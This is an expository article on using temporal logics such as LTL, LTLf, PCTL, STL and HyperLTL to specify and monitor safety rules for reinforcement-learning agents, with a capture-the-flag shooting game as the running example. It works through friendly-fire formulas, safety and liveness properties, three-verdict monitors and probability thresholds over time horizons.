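# Temporal logic specification of safety requirements for learning agents in game environments

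## Learning agents, scores and rules about whole runs

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing events over time, including what must always hold, what must never happen and what must eventually happen. Engineers have used it since the late 1970s to state what computer programs have to do. Since about 2014, researchers have also applied it to agents that learn by trial and error, mostly for safety. They start with a requirement in ordinary language, such as "never shoot a teammate", and rewrite it as a specification, a formula that each run of the agent either satisfies or violates. They then use the formula to check, restrict or train the agent. Many of the experiments use games, where a program can record everything that happens and mistakes do no harm.

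In a shooting game where two teams try to carry off each other's flag, one of the players might be a learning agent. At each step, the agent observes the state of the game (where the players stand, how healthy they are, who holds which flag) and chooses an action, such as moving, turning or firing. It then receives a reward, which is a number the designer has assigned to what just happened. The next state depends on the agent's action, the other players and chance. A policy gives, for every state, the probability that the agent chooses each action. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a poor policy and shifts it over many matches towards the actions that brought more reward.

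The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S with a starting state, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the game got there. The agent does not know the probabilities and has to discover their effects by playing. Its goal, in the formulation of Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is the policy

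π* = arg max_π E_π [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

This is the policy π with the highest expected total reward, where a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. The formula contains a sum and an average, and both make it hard to express a rule that something must never happen.

### Why a penalty is not a rule

Deducting points for friendly fire may not prevent it, even when an agent has correctly learned to maximise its expected reward. Suppose a shot gains 10 points and has a 5% chance of hitting a teammate, which carries a penalty of 100. The expected value of the shot is 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +5 points, so the agent will fire whenever the same situation comes up. After a hundred such shots, it will be about 500 points ahead and will have hit about five teammates.

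Only a penalty above 10 / 0.05 = 200 deters this shot. If a shot gains g points and hits a teammate with probability p, the penalty has to exceed g/p, so the right figure varies with the situation. A penalty of 250 stops the 5% shots, but a 3% shot is still worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 points on average, and a hundred such shots have about a 95% chance of hitting at least one teammate. A penalty of a million deters any shot with a risk above one in 100,000, which in a crowded game may be every shot.

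In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty to the reward function having to both define the task and guide the agent while it learns. A reward that suits one purpose may not suit the other. The designer has to decide how large rewards should be relative to penalties, when to give them and how often. A poor choice can let the agent collect points without doing what the designer intended.

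Discounting weakens a penalty further when the harm comes late. Suppose laying a mine gains 10 points immediately but carries a 5% risk of hitting a teammate 100 steps later. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 250 is discounted to about 92, so laying the mine has an expected value of about +5.4. The same penalty would have prevented an immediate shot with the same gain and risk.

A common remedy is to keep the harm out of the score and cap it separately. The agent then maximises reward subject to the condition that the expected total cost stays below some threshold d. If each friendly hit costs 1 and d is 0.1 per match, the designer no longer has to decide how many points a hit should lose. But the cap applies to an average, so one hit in every tenth match meets it, as do ten hits in one match out of a hundred. Goodall and colleagues object that such constraints control an expectation and "not every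 trajectory", and that under discounting a policy can meet the cap by pushing violations far into the future. In theory, a cap of exactly zero would avoid both problems, since the expected cost can be zero only if the probability of any hit is zero. In practice, a popular family of training methods, which adjusts the weight on the cost as learning goes on, often goes above and below the cap repeatedly during training.

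A logical specification assigns each run a 1 if the run satisfies it and a 0 if the run violates it. If the specification forbids friendly hits, a run with one friendly hit gets a 0 however many points it earned. The designer can then ask for the policy with the most reward among those whose runs satisfy the specification with probability at least 1 − ε. Someone still has to choose ε, the tolerated probability of breaking the rule. Setting ε = 0 rules out every shot with any risk of a friendly hit, which may leave the agent with hardly any shots. But people can discuss ε without knowing what a flag is worth in points, and earning more points does not raise the tolerated probability.

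### Traces and propositions

To judge a whole run, one needs a record of it in terms that the rule can use. The game's own state is too detailed: it may hold thousands of numbers, or nothing but the pixels on a screen. The designer therefore picks a few atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each step. For the shooting game these might be:

- *fire*: the agent fires at this step
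- *hit*: a shot by the agent hits a teammate at this step
- *flag*: the agent is carrying the enemy flag
- *signal*: the signal to attack sounds at this step

A labelling function is a program that reads the state and returns the set of propositions true in it. Goodall and colleagues use two propositions, *ghost* and *food*, in a small version of Pac-Man. Their function includes *ghost* in the label when Pac-Man and the ghost occupy the same square, and *food* when Pac-Man picks up the food. Each state gets one of four labels: neither proposition, *ghost* only, *food* only, or both.

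Applying the labelling function to each state of a run in turn produces a trace, such as {fire}, {}, {fire, flag}, {hit}. Each pair of braces lists the propositions that are true at that step, and empty braces mean that none are. The trace omits everything else about the run, so no formula over these propositions can distinguish two matches with the same trace.

A formula about a trace can refer directly to the order of events, whereas a reward of the form R(s, a) depends only on the current state and action. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to travel to a target and then return to where it started. Halfway along the route, the right direction depends on whether the agent has already been to the target, which cannot be determined from its location alone. A designer using such a reward can add that fact to the state.

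### The operators of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines propositions with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and adds operators for time. Its traces are infinite, with steps numbered 0, 1, 2, … A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and each example trace continues with empty steps forever.

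| Operator | True at step i exactly when | Example | A trace that satisfies it | A trace that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ is true at step i and at every later step | G ¬hit | {fire}, {}, {fire} | {fire}, {hit} |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at step i or at some later step | F flag | {}, {fire}, {flag} | {}, {fire}, {} |
| X φ (next) | φ is true at step i + 1 | X fire | {}, {fire} | {fire}, {} |
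| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j | ¬fire U signal | {}, {}, {signal}, {fire} | {}, {fire}, {signal} |
| φ W ψ (until, if ever) | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true at step i and forever after | ¬fire W signal | {}, {}, {} | {}, {fire}, {signal} |

U and W differ on a trace where the signal never sounds and the agent never fires. This trace satisfies W, because the agent has kept to "hold your fire until the signal, if it comes", but it violates U, which also requires the signal to come. Under U, an agent that does not control the signal could therefore break the rule through no act of its own.

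The formula ¬fire U signal places no condition on what the agent does after the signal, although "Hold your fire until the signal" suggests to most listeners that firing then begins. The future also includes the present, so F flag is true if the agent already has the flag, and φ U ψ is true if ψ holds now, even if φ has never been true.

Formulas can be nested, and the outermost operator determines which steps they cover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts with the formula r ∨ X g, which requires only that r is true at step 0 or g is true at step 1. It then wraps the formula in G to get G(r ∨ X g), which has to hold at every step. The G is easy to forget. Without it, the formula fire → ¬flag forbids the agent to fire while carrying the flag only at step 0, and permits it for the rest of the match.

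The order of the operators also matters. Suppose the agent holds the flag at every other step, forever. Then GF flag is true, because after any point there is another step with the flag, but FG flag is false, because the agent never keeps it for good.

The operators X and U, together with ¬ and ∧, are enough to express everything in the language. F φ is the same as "true U φ", and G φ is the same as ¬F¬φ, because something always holds if its opposite never happens. The remaining symbols are there for readability.

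Alechina and Logan, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, write several rules for the building game Minecraft in this notation. "Always avoid zombies" becomes G ¬near_zombie. "Collect wood and iron in any order, and use the factory afterwards" becomes F(got_wood ∧ F used_factory) ∧ F(got_iron ∧ F used_factory). For an agent that has to shelter in the shed from nightfall until morning, they write G(is_night → at_shed). This last formula does not need U to express "until", because G applies the condition at every step and the condition stops requiring the agent to be in the shed when night ends.

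### From programs that never stop to games that do

The infinite traces are a legacy of the logic's first application. Vardi (2008), in *From Church and Prior to PSL*, credits modern temporal logic to the philosopher Arthur Prior, who devised a formal logic of tense in the 1950s. Vardi dates its "big bang" in computer science to Amir Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Pnueli wanted a single way to reason about sequential programs and concurrent ones, in which several processes run side by side. The classical approach compared a program's final output with its input. This doesn't work for an operating system, which is not supposed to finish. Its users want it to eventually answer every request, or G(request → F grant) in today's notation. Pnueli adapted the operators F and G from tense logic, and X and U became part of the standard language later.

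Researchers began applying temporal logic to reinforcement learning almost forty years later. The earliest work on learning under temporal logic that Jothimurugan and colleagues cite is from 2014. In *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) presented what they believed to be the first method for optimising an unknown reward in an uncontrolled environment while satisfying a given temporal logic specification. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation.

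A match ends, and so does nearly every training episode, so their rules can be written in LTLf, which is LTL read over finite traces. LTLf uses the same symbols as LTL, and De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* gives the exact definitions. G φ means that φ holds from the current step to the last one, so G ¬hit applies only until the match ends. F φ means that φ holds at some step from the current one to the last, so the end of the match is the deadline for φ.

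On a finite trace, GF flag and FG flag both mean that the agent has the flag at the last step, so GF can no longer express "again and again". Other formulas become impossible to satisfy. One example requires that red hold the flag at some point, that blue hold it at some point after every red possession, that red hold it at some point after every blue one, and that they never hold it together. An endless match can satisfy this, but a finite one can't, because its last possession would need another after it.

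X needs the most care. In LTLf, X φ is true only if there is a next step and φ holds there, so at the last step it is false whatever φ is. Suppose the requirement is "never fire at two steps in a row" and the designer writes G(fire → X ¬fire). An agent that plays {fire}, {}, {fire} obeys the requirement, but if the match ends there, the trace violates the formula because no step follows the final shot. The designer has accidentally banned firing at the last step. The designer can fix this with the weak next operator, written ¬X¬φ, which means "if there is a next step, then φ holds there". The formula becomes G(fire → ¬X fire). On infinite traces X ¬fire and ¬X fire are equivalent, so someone who learned LTL on programs that never stop has had no reason to distinguish them.

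This mistake has occurred in print. In *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali used a computer to test the standard formulas of Declare, a language for describing business processes. They checked whether each formula has the same truth value on a finite trace as on that trace followed forever by steps where nothing happens. Seventeen of the eighteen formulas passed. The other was meant to prevent a second task from directly following a first, but its X also prevented the first task from being the last in the process. De Giacomo and colleagues say the informal description in the Declare papers did not account for this.

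### Checking the agent and checking the formula

In the Declare case, the formula itself was wrong, so no test of a process against it would have revealed the error. Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, which here means whether the agent's traces satisfy the formula, either all of them or with the required probability. Validation checks whether the formula expresses what people want.

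Verification is a mathematical question once the formula, the labelling function and a model of the agent and its game are in place. If the system has finitely many states, a program called a model checker can answer it, but a large game may have far too many states for that, in which case people play many matches and count violations. Validation has no such procedure, because it involves a comparison with something that exists only in ordinary language and people's intentions. A computer can help, as it did for De Giacomo and colleagues by showing that two readings of a formula differ, but somebody still had to check the informal description to see which reading was intended. The labelling function needs the same scrutiny. If it sets *hit* only for bullets, verification will correctly show that an agent that throws grenades at its own side satisfies G ¬hit in every match.

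In this field, "game" can mean either the shooting game that the agent plays or a mathematical contest between two parties, the system and its environment. In the version of the contest that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the environment moves first at each step, the system responds, and the system wins if the play never enters an unsafe state. Solving this synthesis game means finding a way for the system to win whatever the environment does, and shields are derived from such solutions. The environment includes chance and the agent's own teammates as well as its opponents, so a teammate who steps into the line of fire counts as making a move against the agent in the synthesis game.

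## Kinds of temporal property and what can violate them

An agent that shoots a teammate at step 40 violates G ¬hit at that step. An agent that has gone 10,000 steps without the flag has not violated F flag, because it may pick up the flag at step 10,001. This difference matters because a program that watches the agent can react to a violation only if the violation becomes certain at some step.

### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

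The standard definitions come from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property as a set of infinite traces, namely those that meet the requirement. To fit in a run that ends, they repeat its final state forever. Let P be a property, and write uw for the finite trace u followed by the infinite trace w. A useful term from Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, is the bad prefix. A finite trace u is a bad prefix for P if uw lies outside P for every infinite trace w, so that no continuation can redeem it. Then:

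- P is a **safety property** if every trace outside P begins with a bad prefix.
- P is a **liveness property** if no finite trace is a bad prefix, which means that for every u there is some w with uw in P.

Any extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so the shortest bad prefix of a trace ends at the step where the violation becomes certain.

The requirement "never hit a teammate", written G ¬hit, is a safety property because every trace that violates it contains a first hit, and nothing that happens later can undo that hit. For example, the trace {fire}, {}, {hit} is a bad prefix.

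"Reach the flag", written F flag, is a liveness property. Whatever the agent has done so far, a continuation in which it picks up the flag satisfies the formula. An infinite trace in which the agent never picks up the flag violates the formula, but the violation does not become certain at any step.

A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "reach the flag within 30 steps" is a safety property because any trace with no flag from step 0 to step 30 is a bad prefix. In LTL it is flag ∨ X(flag ∨ X(flag ∨ …)) with thirty X's, or F≤30 flag for short. The end of a match also works as a deadline, but if nobody knows in advance when the match will end, an observer can't declare a violation before the final step. Software that evaluates such formulas must distinguish finished traces from unfinished ones. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic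 Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add an explicit end marker to each trace and count any trace without one as incomplete and unsatisfied.

The requirement "hold fire until the target is identified" can be written with W or U, and the choice determines whether it is a safety property. The proposition *identified* means "the agent identifies the target at this step". The formula (¬fire) W identified is a safety property, because an agent can violate it only by firing too early, and the trace up to that shot is a bad prefix. The formula (¬fire) U identified also requires the agent to identify the target eventually. An agent that waits forever violates it without producing a bad prefix, so it is not a safety property. It is not a liveness property either, because the one-step trace {fire}, in which the agent fires without identifying the target,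 is a bad prefix.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They split "until" as an example, and in the shooting game the split is

(¬fire) U identified = ((¬fire) W identified) ∧ F identified

Their proof uses topology, but the construction can be followed without it. Let S be the set of traces that have no bad prefix for P. S contains P, because a trace in P cannot begin with a bad prefix. S is also a safety property, because a trace outside S begins with a bad prefix for P, and every continuation of that prefix is also outside S. Let L be the set of traces that are either in P or outside S. A trace in both S and L must be in P, and every trace in P is in both, so P = S ∩ L. L is a liveness property because no finite trace u is a bad prefix for L. If u is a bad prefix for P, all its continuations are outside S and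 therefore in L. If u is not a bad prefix for P, at least one continuation is in P and therefore in L.

A theorem in the same paper states that every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two different states. For example, "never hit a teammate, or from some point on hold the flag forever" and "never hit a teammate, or from some point on be without the flag forever" are both liveness properties, because no finite stretch of play can violate either one. But an agent can't both hold the flag forever and be without it forever, so an agent that satisfies both properties never hits a teammate. A designer who checks requirements one at a time could miss that these two together prohibit hitting a teammate.

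It isn't always obvious which kind of property a formula expresses. Kupferman and Vardi give a sufficient condition for safety, which is that negations appear only directly before propositions and the only temporal operators are G and X. Some safety properties, such as (¬fire) W identified, cannot be expressed with G and X alone. Alechina and Logan's *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields* nevertheless uses these operators to define "safety LTL" and describes it as equivalent to the definition by bad prefixes. Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula expresses a safety property is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

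### A monitor for "hold fire until the target is identified"

A monitor is a small automaton that reads a trace step by step and reports a verdict on the trace so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that it needs three verdicts. "Violated" means the trace so far is a bad prefix. "Satisfied" means it is a good prefix, so the formula holds however play continues. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive". A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report success or failure before anything relevant had happened.

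A monitor for (¬fire) W identified needs only three states, one for each verdict. It starts in *waiting*, and the table gives its next state for each possible label.

| Current state | Verdict | {} | {fire} | {identified} | {fire, identified} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | inconclusive | waiting | broken | released | released |
| released | satisfied | released | released | released | released |
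| broken | violated | broken | broken | broken | broken |

The last column follows from the definition of W, which forbids firing only before the identification step. An agent that identifies and fires in the same step therefore complies. If the designer wants at least one step between the two, the formula must change.

Here is the monitor at work on two traces:

| Step | Trace A | Monitor after reading A | Trace B | Monitor after reading B |
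|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | waiting | {} | waiting |
| 1 | {identified} | released | {} | waiting |
| 2 | {} | released | {} | waiting |
| 3 | {fire} | released | {fire} | broken |

At step 3 the two labels are identical, but the shot in trace A is allowed and the shot in trace B is not. Any rule that depends only on the current frame receives the same input in both cases, so it must either miss the violation in B or block the allowed shot in A.

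The monitor succeeds because its state records whether the identification has happened. Some games show this in the current frame by keeping a marker over an identified target for the rest of the match. Alechina and Logan observe that most methods for provably safe reinforcement learning use only the current state to decide which actions are safe, and they use temporal logic to take more than the current state into account.

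With several targets, the formula (¬fire) W identified is too permissive, because the first identification allows the agent to fire at anything. Putting G in front does not fix this. G((¬fire) W identified) is equivalent to G(fire → identified), since at the step of any shot the W formula can be true only if the identification happens at that same step. This is a much stricter rule, and it depends only on the current frame instead of the history. A separate formula (¬fireₖ) W identifiedₖ for each target k, with its own pair of propositions, solves the problem and gives each target its own three-state monitor.

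For a longer formula, a program can build the monitor. The construction of Bauer and colleagues uses Büchi automata, which are finite automata that read infinite traces and accept a trace if they can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. It works as follows:

1. Build one Büchi automaton that accepts the traces satisfying the formula and another that accepts the traces violating it.
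2. In each automaton, mark every state from which it can still accept some continuation.
3. Read the trace with both automata, keeping track of all the states each could be in. If the automaton for satisfying traces has no marked state left, the verdict is "violated". If the automaton for violating traces has none left, the verdict is "satisfied". If both still have one, the verdict is "inconclusive".
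4. Merge states that can never lead to different verdicts.

Their example is a C++ program that must not start a thread before initialisation has finished, written (¬spawn) U init. The combined automaton has four states, which merging reduces to three. Replacing *spawn* with *fire* and *init* with *identified* gives the monitor in the table above. U and W therefore have the same monitor, because no finite part of the one trace on which they differ is enough to distinguish them. In a match that ends, the final state does distinguish them. If the monitor is still in *waiting*, the agent has satisfied W and violated U.

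The number of states in the monitor can grow doubly exponentially with the length n of the formula, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. But when Bauer and colleagues built monitors for a widely used collection of specification patterns, almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

The construction also gives each verdict as early as the formula permits. For example, G(¬hit ∨ (X flag ∧ X ¬flag)), adapted from a formula of Kupferman and Vardi, allows a hit only if the agent both has and lacks the flag at the next step. This is impossible, so the trace up to the first hit is already a bad prefix. A monitor that checked the parts of the formula one by one would not report the violation until the next step.

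### What a monitor can and cannot conclude

Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification* that once a monitor has reported "satisfied" or "violated", the verdict is permanent. However, a monitor may never reach either verdict. The table lists the earliest conclusive evidence for the requirements discussed so far, and for "take the flag again and again" on an endless trace.

| Formula | Kind | Earliest proof of violation | Earliest proof of satisfaction |
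|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬hit | safety | first hit | none |
| F flag | liveness | none | first step with the flag |
| F≤30 flag | safety | step 30, if there has been no flag | first step with the flag |
| (¬fire) W identified | safety | a shot before identification | identification without an earlier shot |
| (¬fire) U identified | neither | a shot before identification | identification without an earlier shot |
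| GF flag | liveness | none | none |

The asymmetry in the first row complicates certifying an agent, because observed play can prove that the agent breaks the friendly-fire rule but not that it never will. For GF flag, a monitor reports "inconclusive" forever. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010) notes that most liveness properties are unsuited to monitors because they may have no good or bad prefixes to settle the answer.

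Researchers disagree about when to call a property monitorable. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls a property "bad monitorable" if it has at least one bad prefix or if every trace satisfies it. Bollig's stricter definition requires that a conclusive verdict remain reachable from every point. Suppose the rule is "if the signal sounds at step 0, take the flag again and again; otherwise never hit a teammate". This rule has bad prefixes, so it meets the weaker definition. But if the signal sounds at step 0, no later event can settle whether the rule is satisfied, and the monitor is useless from then on. The stricter definition is the better guide for a designer, who does not know in advance how the match will go.

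A monitor can reach a verdict earlier if it uses information about the game. The definition of a bad prefix considers every continuation of the labels, including those that the game makes impossible. At step 29, with the flag on the far side of the map, the trace is not yet a bad prefix for F≤30 flag, because the definition allows *flag* to be true at the next step. Bollig defines monitors relative to a model of the system, which excludes such continuations. A monitor whose model includes players' running speed could report the failure long before step 30. If the model also tracks ammunition, the monitor could report that G ¬hit is satisfied as soon as the agent's last bullet has landed, provided the map contains no more.

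### Probability, and why a threshold needs a horizon

LTL has no operator for probability, so a designer who tolerates a small probability ε of breaking a rule has to state ε outside the formula.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts the probability limit inside the formula. Katoen explains in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems* that its main operator sets a threshold on the probability of a set of paths. The formula P<p(φ) is true in a state if a run that starts there satisfies φ with probability below p. The threshold can also use ≤, > or ≥. φ may use X, U and a bounded version of U, written Φ U≤n Ψ, which requires Ψ to become true within n steps. F≤n Ψ is short for "true U≤n Ψ". The probabilities depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so its policy has to be fixed first.

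A limit on friendly fire might be

P<0.01(F≤1000 hit)

which means that the probability of hitting a teammate within 1,000 steps is below 1%. Since a P formula is itself true or false in each state, it can appear inside another one. P<0.05(F≤10 P≥0.5(X hit)) requires a probability below 5% of getting, within ten steps, into a situation where the next step has at least an even chance of a hit.

The number 1,000 matters as much as the 1%. Suppose the probability of a hit at each step, given no earlier hit, is 0.001. The probability of no hit in n steps is then 0.999ⁿ, so the probability of at least one hit is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

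| Steps | Probability of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

At 60 steps per second, 1,000 steps is less than 17 seconds of play. The same agent has a 0.1% risk over one step and a 63% risk over 1,000 steps, so a risk threshold has no definite meaning without a horizon. To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, the agent needs a risk per step below about 0.00001, a hundredth of the value in the table.

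If play never ends and the risk per step stays constant, the probability of a hit approaches 1, however small the risk is. For this reason, Alechina and Logan use finite episodes when setting probability limits, since any such limit over an infinite run would amount to an absolute ban. But a limit over a short horizon can allow a high risk over a longer run. They describe a drone-delivery experiment that limited risk to 5% over 20 steps. An agent that used up a 5% allowance in each of 50 successive windows would have about a 92% chance of a violation over 1,000 steps (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

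Sometimes the horizon is implicit. *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors* (El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León, 2021) uses a game in which three agents collect flags from rooms guarded by cameras. One requirement, P<0.15(F captured₁), is that the cameras catch agent 1 with a probability below 15%. The limit for agents 2 and 3 is 30%, which suits a team where some robots are more valuable than others. The formulas have no step bound, but an agent's run ends when it reaches the goal or a camera catches it, and the episode has a maximum length.

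Walking openly between Hall A and Room A carries an 18% risk of detection, which exceeds agent 1's limit, so the agent cannot do it even once. Moving out of sight lowers the risk to 6% per crossing. If that applies in both directions, a round trip has a risk of 1 − 0.94² ≈ 11.6%. Visiting a second room with a 5% risk each way raises the total to about 20%. Agent 1 can therefore visit either room but not both, even though each crossing alone is within its limit.

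### Distances, time windows and degrees of satisfaction

The proposition *hit* is false whether a shot misses a teammate by a centimetre or by ten metres. A designer could define another proposition, "the line of fire passes within 1.5 metres of a teammate", but it would still be only true or false. LTL also counts steps instead of measuring time. At 60 steps per second, "within 30 seconds" takes 1,800 nested X's, and the formula has to be rewritten if the frame rate changes.

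Signal temporal logic (STL) formulas refer directly to time intervals and to signals, which are measured quantities that vary over time, rather than to a trace of labels. Nenzi (2019), in *Cyber-Physical Systems*, credits STL to Nickovic and Maler, who in 2004 added statements about real numbers to an earlier logic with time intervals. G[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment between a and b time units from now, and F[a,b] φ means that it holds at some moment in that interval.

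Let c be the distance in metres between the agent's line of fire and the nearest teammate, and d the distance between the agent and the flag. Then

G[0,60](c > 1.5) ∧ F[0,30](d < 1)

requires the agent to keep its aim more than 1.5 metres from every teammate for a minute and to get within a metre of the flag in the first 30 seconds. The notation is compact, but people often misread it: in an experiment by Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, participants judged only 45% of cases correctly.

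STL formulas also have a degree of satisfaction, called robustness. In the description of Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, such measures indicate how far a trajectory is from satisfying or violating a property. The most common version, with ρ(φ, t) for the robustness of φ at time t, is:

- ρ(c > 1.5, t) = c(t) − 1.5
- ρ(d < 1, t) = 1 − d(t)
- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
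- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) = min of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b
- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) = max of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b

"Always" takes the minimum because one bad moment is enough to violate it, and "eventually" takes the maximum because one good moment is enough to satisfy it. The run satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that a result of zero is inconclusive.

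Suppose the game measures c four times during the minute and gets 4.0, 2.1, 1.7 and 3.2 metres. Subtracting 1.5 gives 2.5, 0.6, 0.2 and 1.7, so the robustness of the G formula is 0.2. If d is 12, 6, 0.4 and 3 metres at four moments in the first 30 seconds, the values of 1 − d are −11, −5, 0.6 and −2, and the robustness of the F formula is 0.6. The robustness of the conjunction is the smaller of the two, 0.2. Even if every measurement were wrong by less than 20 centimetres, the run would still satisfy the formula. If the third value of c had been 1.2, the result would have been −0.3, a violation by 30 centimetres.

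The number depends only on the worst moment, so an agent that comes close to hitting a teammate once gets the same score as one that does so throughout the match. When a formula combines different quantities, such as metres and health points, the minimum also depends on the units. Measuring c in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its margin by 100 and can change which part of the formula determines the result.

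### Comparing one trace with another

LTL, PCTL and STL formulas all describe what happens within a run, though PCTL formulas can also specify how likely it is. Some requirements concern the relation between runs. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL to express these. HyperLTL puts quantifiers over traces in front of an LTL formula, with ∀τ meaning "for every trace τ" and ∃τ meaning "for some trace τ". A subscript on each proposition shows which trace it refers to.

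Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *HYPRL*, apply the logic to learning agents. In one of their examples, a firefighter and a medic move around a grid of nine cells, three of which are on fire. The medic has to stay within two cells of the firefighter and must not enter a burning cell before the firefighter has put out the fire there. With τ₁ for the firefighter's trace, τ₂ for the medic's, and *c* for "is in cell c", which is one of the burning cells, part of the requirement is

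∀τ₁ ∃τ₂ ( G(|position_τ₁ − position_τ₂| < 3) ∧ (¬c_τ₂ U c_τ₁) )

For every path the firefighter might take, the medic must have a path that keeps the distance and the order. Two ∀ quantifiers would be far stricter, because every medic path would then have to fit every firefighter path.

If both agents play in the same match, the designer can record them in a single trace with separate propositions for each, and express the distance and order conditions in LTL without needing HyperLTL. However, LTL cannot express the dependence of one path on another or compare what happened in different matches.

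Cheating is an example of the latter. Suppose an agent should fire only on the basis of what it can see, but secretly reads the positions of opponents behind walls from the game's memory. No single match proves this, since a shot at a hidden opponent may have been luck. Two matches can prove it. If *view* stands for everything the agent can see, the requirement is

∀τ₁ ∀τ₂ ( (fire_τ₁ ↔ fire_τ₂) W ¬(view_τ₁ ↔ view_τ₂) )

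The agent must fire at the same steps in both matches as long as it has seen the same things in both. A pair of matches violates the formula if an opponent hides behind a wall in only one of them and the agent fires only in that one while its view is still the same in both. This is a version of noninterference, one of the security policies for which Clarkson and colleagues designed the logic. It suits only agents with a deterministic policy, because an agent that sometimes fires at random could violate the formula without having looked behind the wall.

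## Writing "no friendly fire" as a formula

To translate "never shoot a teammate" into LTL, we have to decide whether the rule is about pulling the trigger or about where the bullet goes, and how it applies when a teammate walks into the bullet. The four drafts below are invented examples that reflect different decisions.

Suppose that a shot takes two steps to land, so a shot fired at step 5 hits whatever is in its path at step 7. Other players are shooting too. The drafts use four propositions:

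- *fire*: the agent fires at this step
- *ally_in_line*: a teammate stands in the agent's line of fire at this step
- *ally_hit*: a shot by anyone hits a teammate at this step
- *ally_hit_by_me*: a shot by the agent hits a teammate at this step (the proposition *hit* under a longer name)

| Draft | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A | G ¬(fire ∧ ally_in_line) | The agent never fires while a teammate is in its line of fire |
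| B | G ¬ally_hit | No shot ever hits a teammate |
| C | G ¬ally_hit_by_me | No shot by the agent ever hits a teammate |
| D | G(fire → XX ¬ally_hit) | Whenever the agent fires, no shot hits a teammate two steps later |

The next table gives the verdict of each draft on five short traces. Every trace continues with empty steps.

| What happens | Steps 0, 1, 2 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
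| 1. A teammate steps into a clear line after the shot | {fire}, {ally_in_line}, {ally_in_line, ally_hit, ally_hit_by_me} | satisfied | violated | violated | violated |
| 2. The agent fires with a teammate in line, and the shot misses | {fire, ally_in_line}, {}, {} | violated | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| 3. Another player's shot hits a teammate while the agent holds its fire | {}, {}, {ally_hit} | satisfied | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
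| 4. The same, but the agent fired at an enemy two steps earlier | {fire}, {}, {ally_hit} | satisfied | violated | satisfied | violated |
| 5. The agent never fires | {}, {}, {} | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

Draft A allows trace 1, in which the agent's bullet hits a teammate. Draft B holds the agent responsible for everyone's shots, so an agent standing still at the far end of the map can violate it. That might suit a bodyguard, but "never shoot a teammate" doesn't mean that. Draft C is the closest to the ordinary sentence, but it allows the reckless shot in trace 2 because it happened to miss. Draft D attributes the coincidence in trace 4 to the agent.

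Draft D is still useful if every shot takes exactly two steps to land. A hit by the agent then always comes two steps after it fired, so any trace that violates C also violates D, and checking D does not require knowing whose bullet it was. However, D produces false alarms. If other players hit teammates on 2% of steps and the agent fires 100 shots at unrelated times, D will record two false violations on average, and at least one in about 87% of matches. D can also miss the agent's hits if distant shots take three steps to land. In a match that ends, D's two X's forbid firing during the last two steps, so the designer has to write G(fire → ¬XX ally_hit) instead.

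### Actions, outcomes and causes

Draft A restricts an action, and the other three concern outcomes. A program could detect a violation of A when the agent chooses to fire and still stop the shot, but a violation of C only becomes visible two steps later, which is too late to prevent it.

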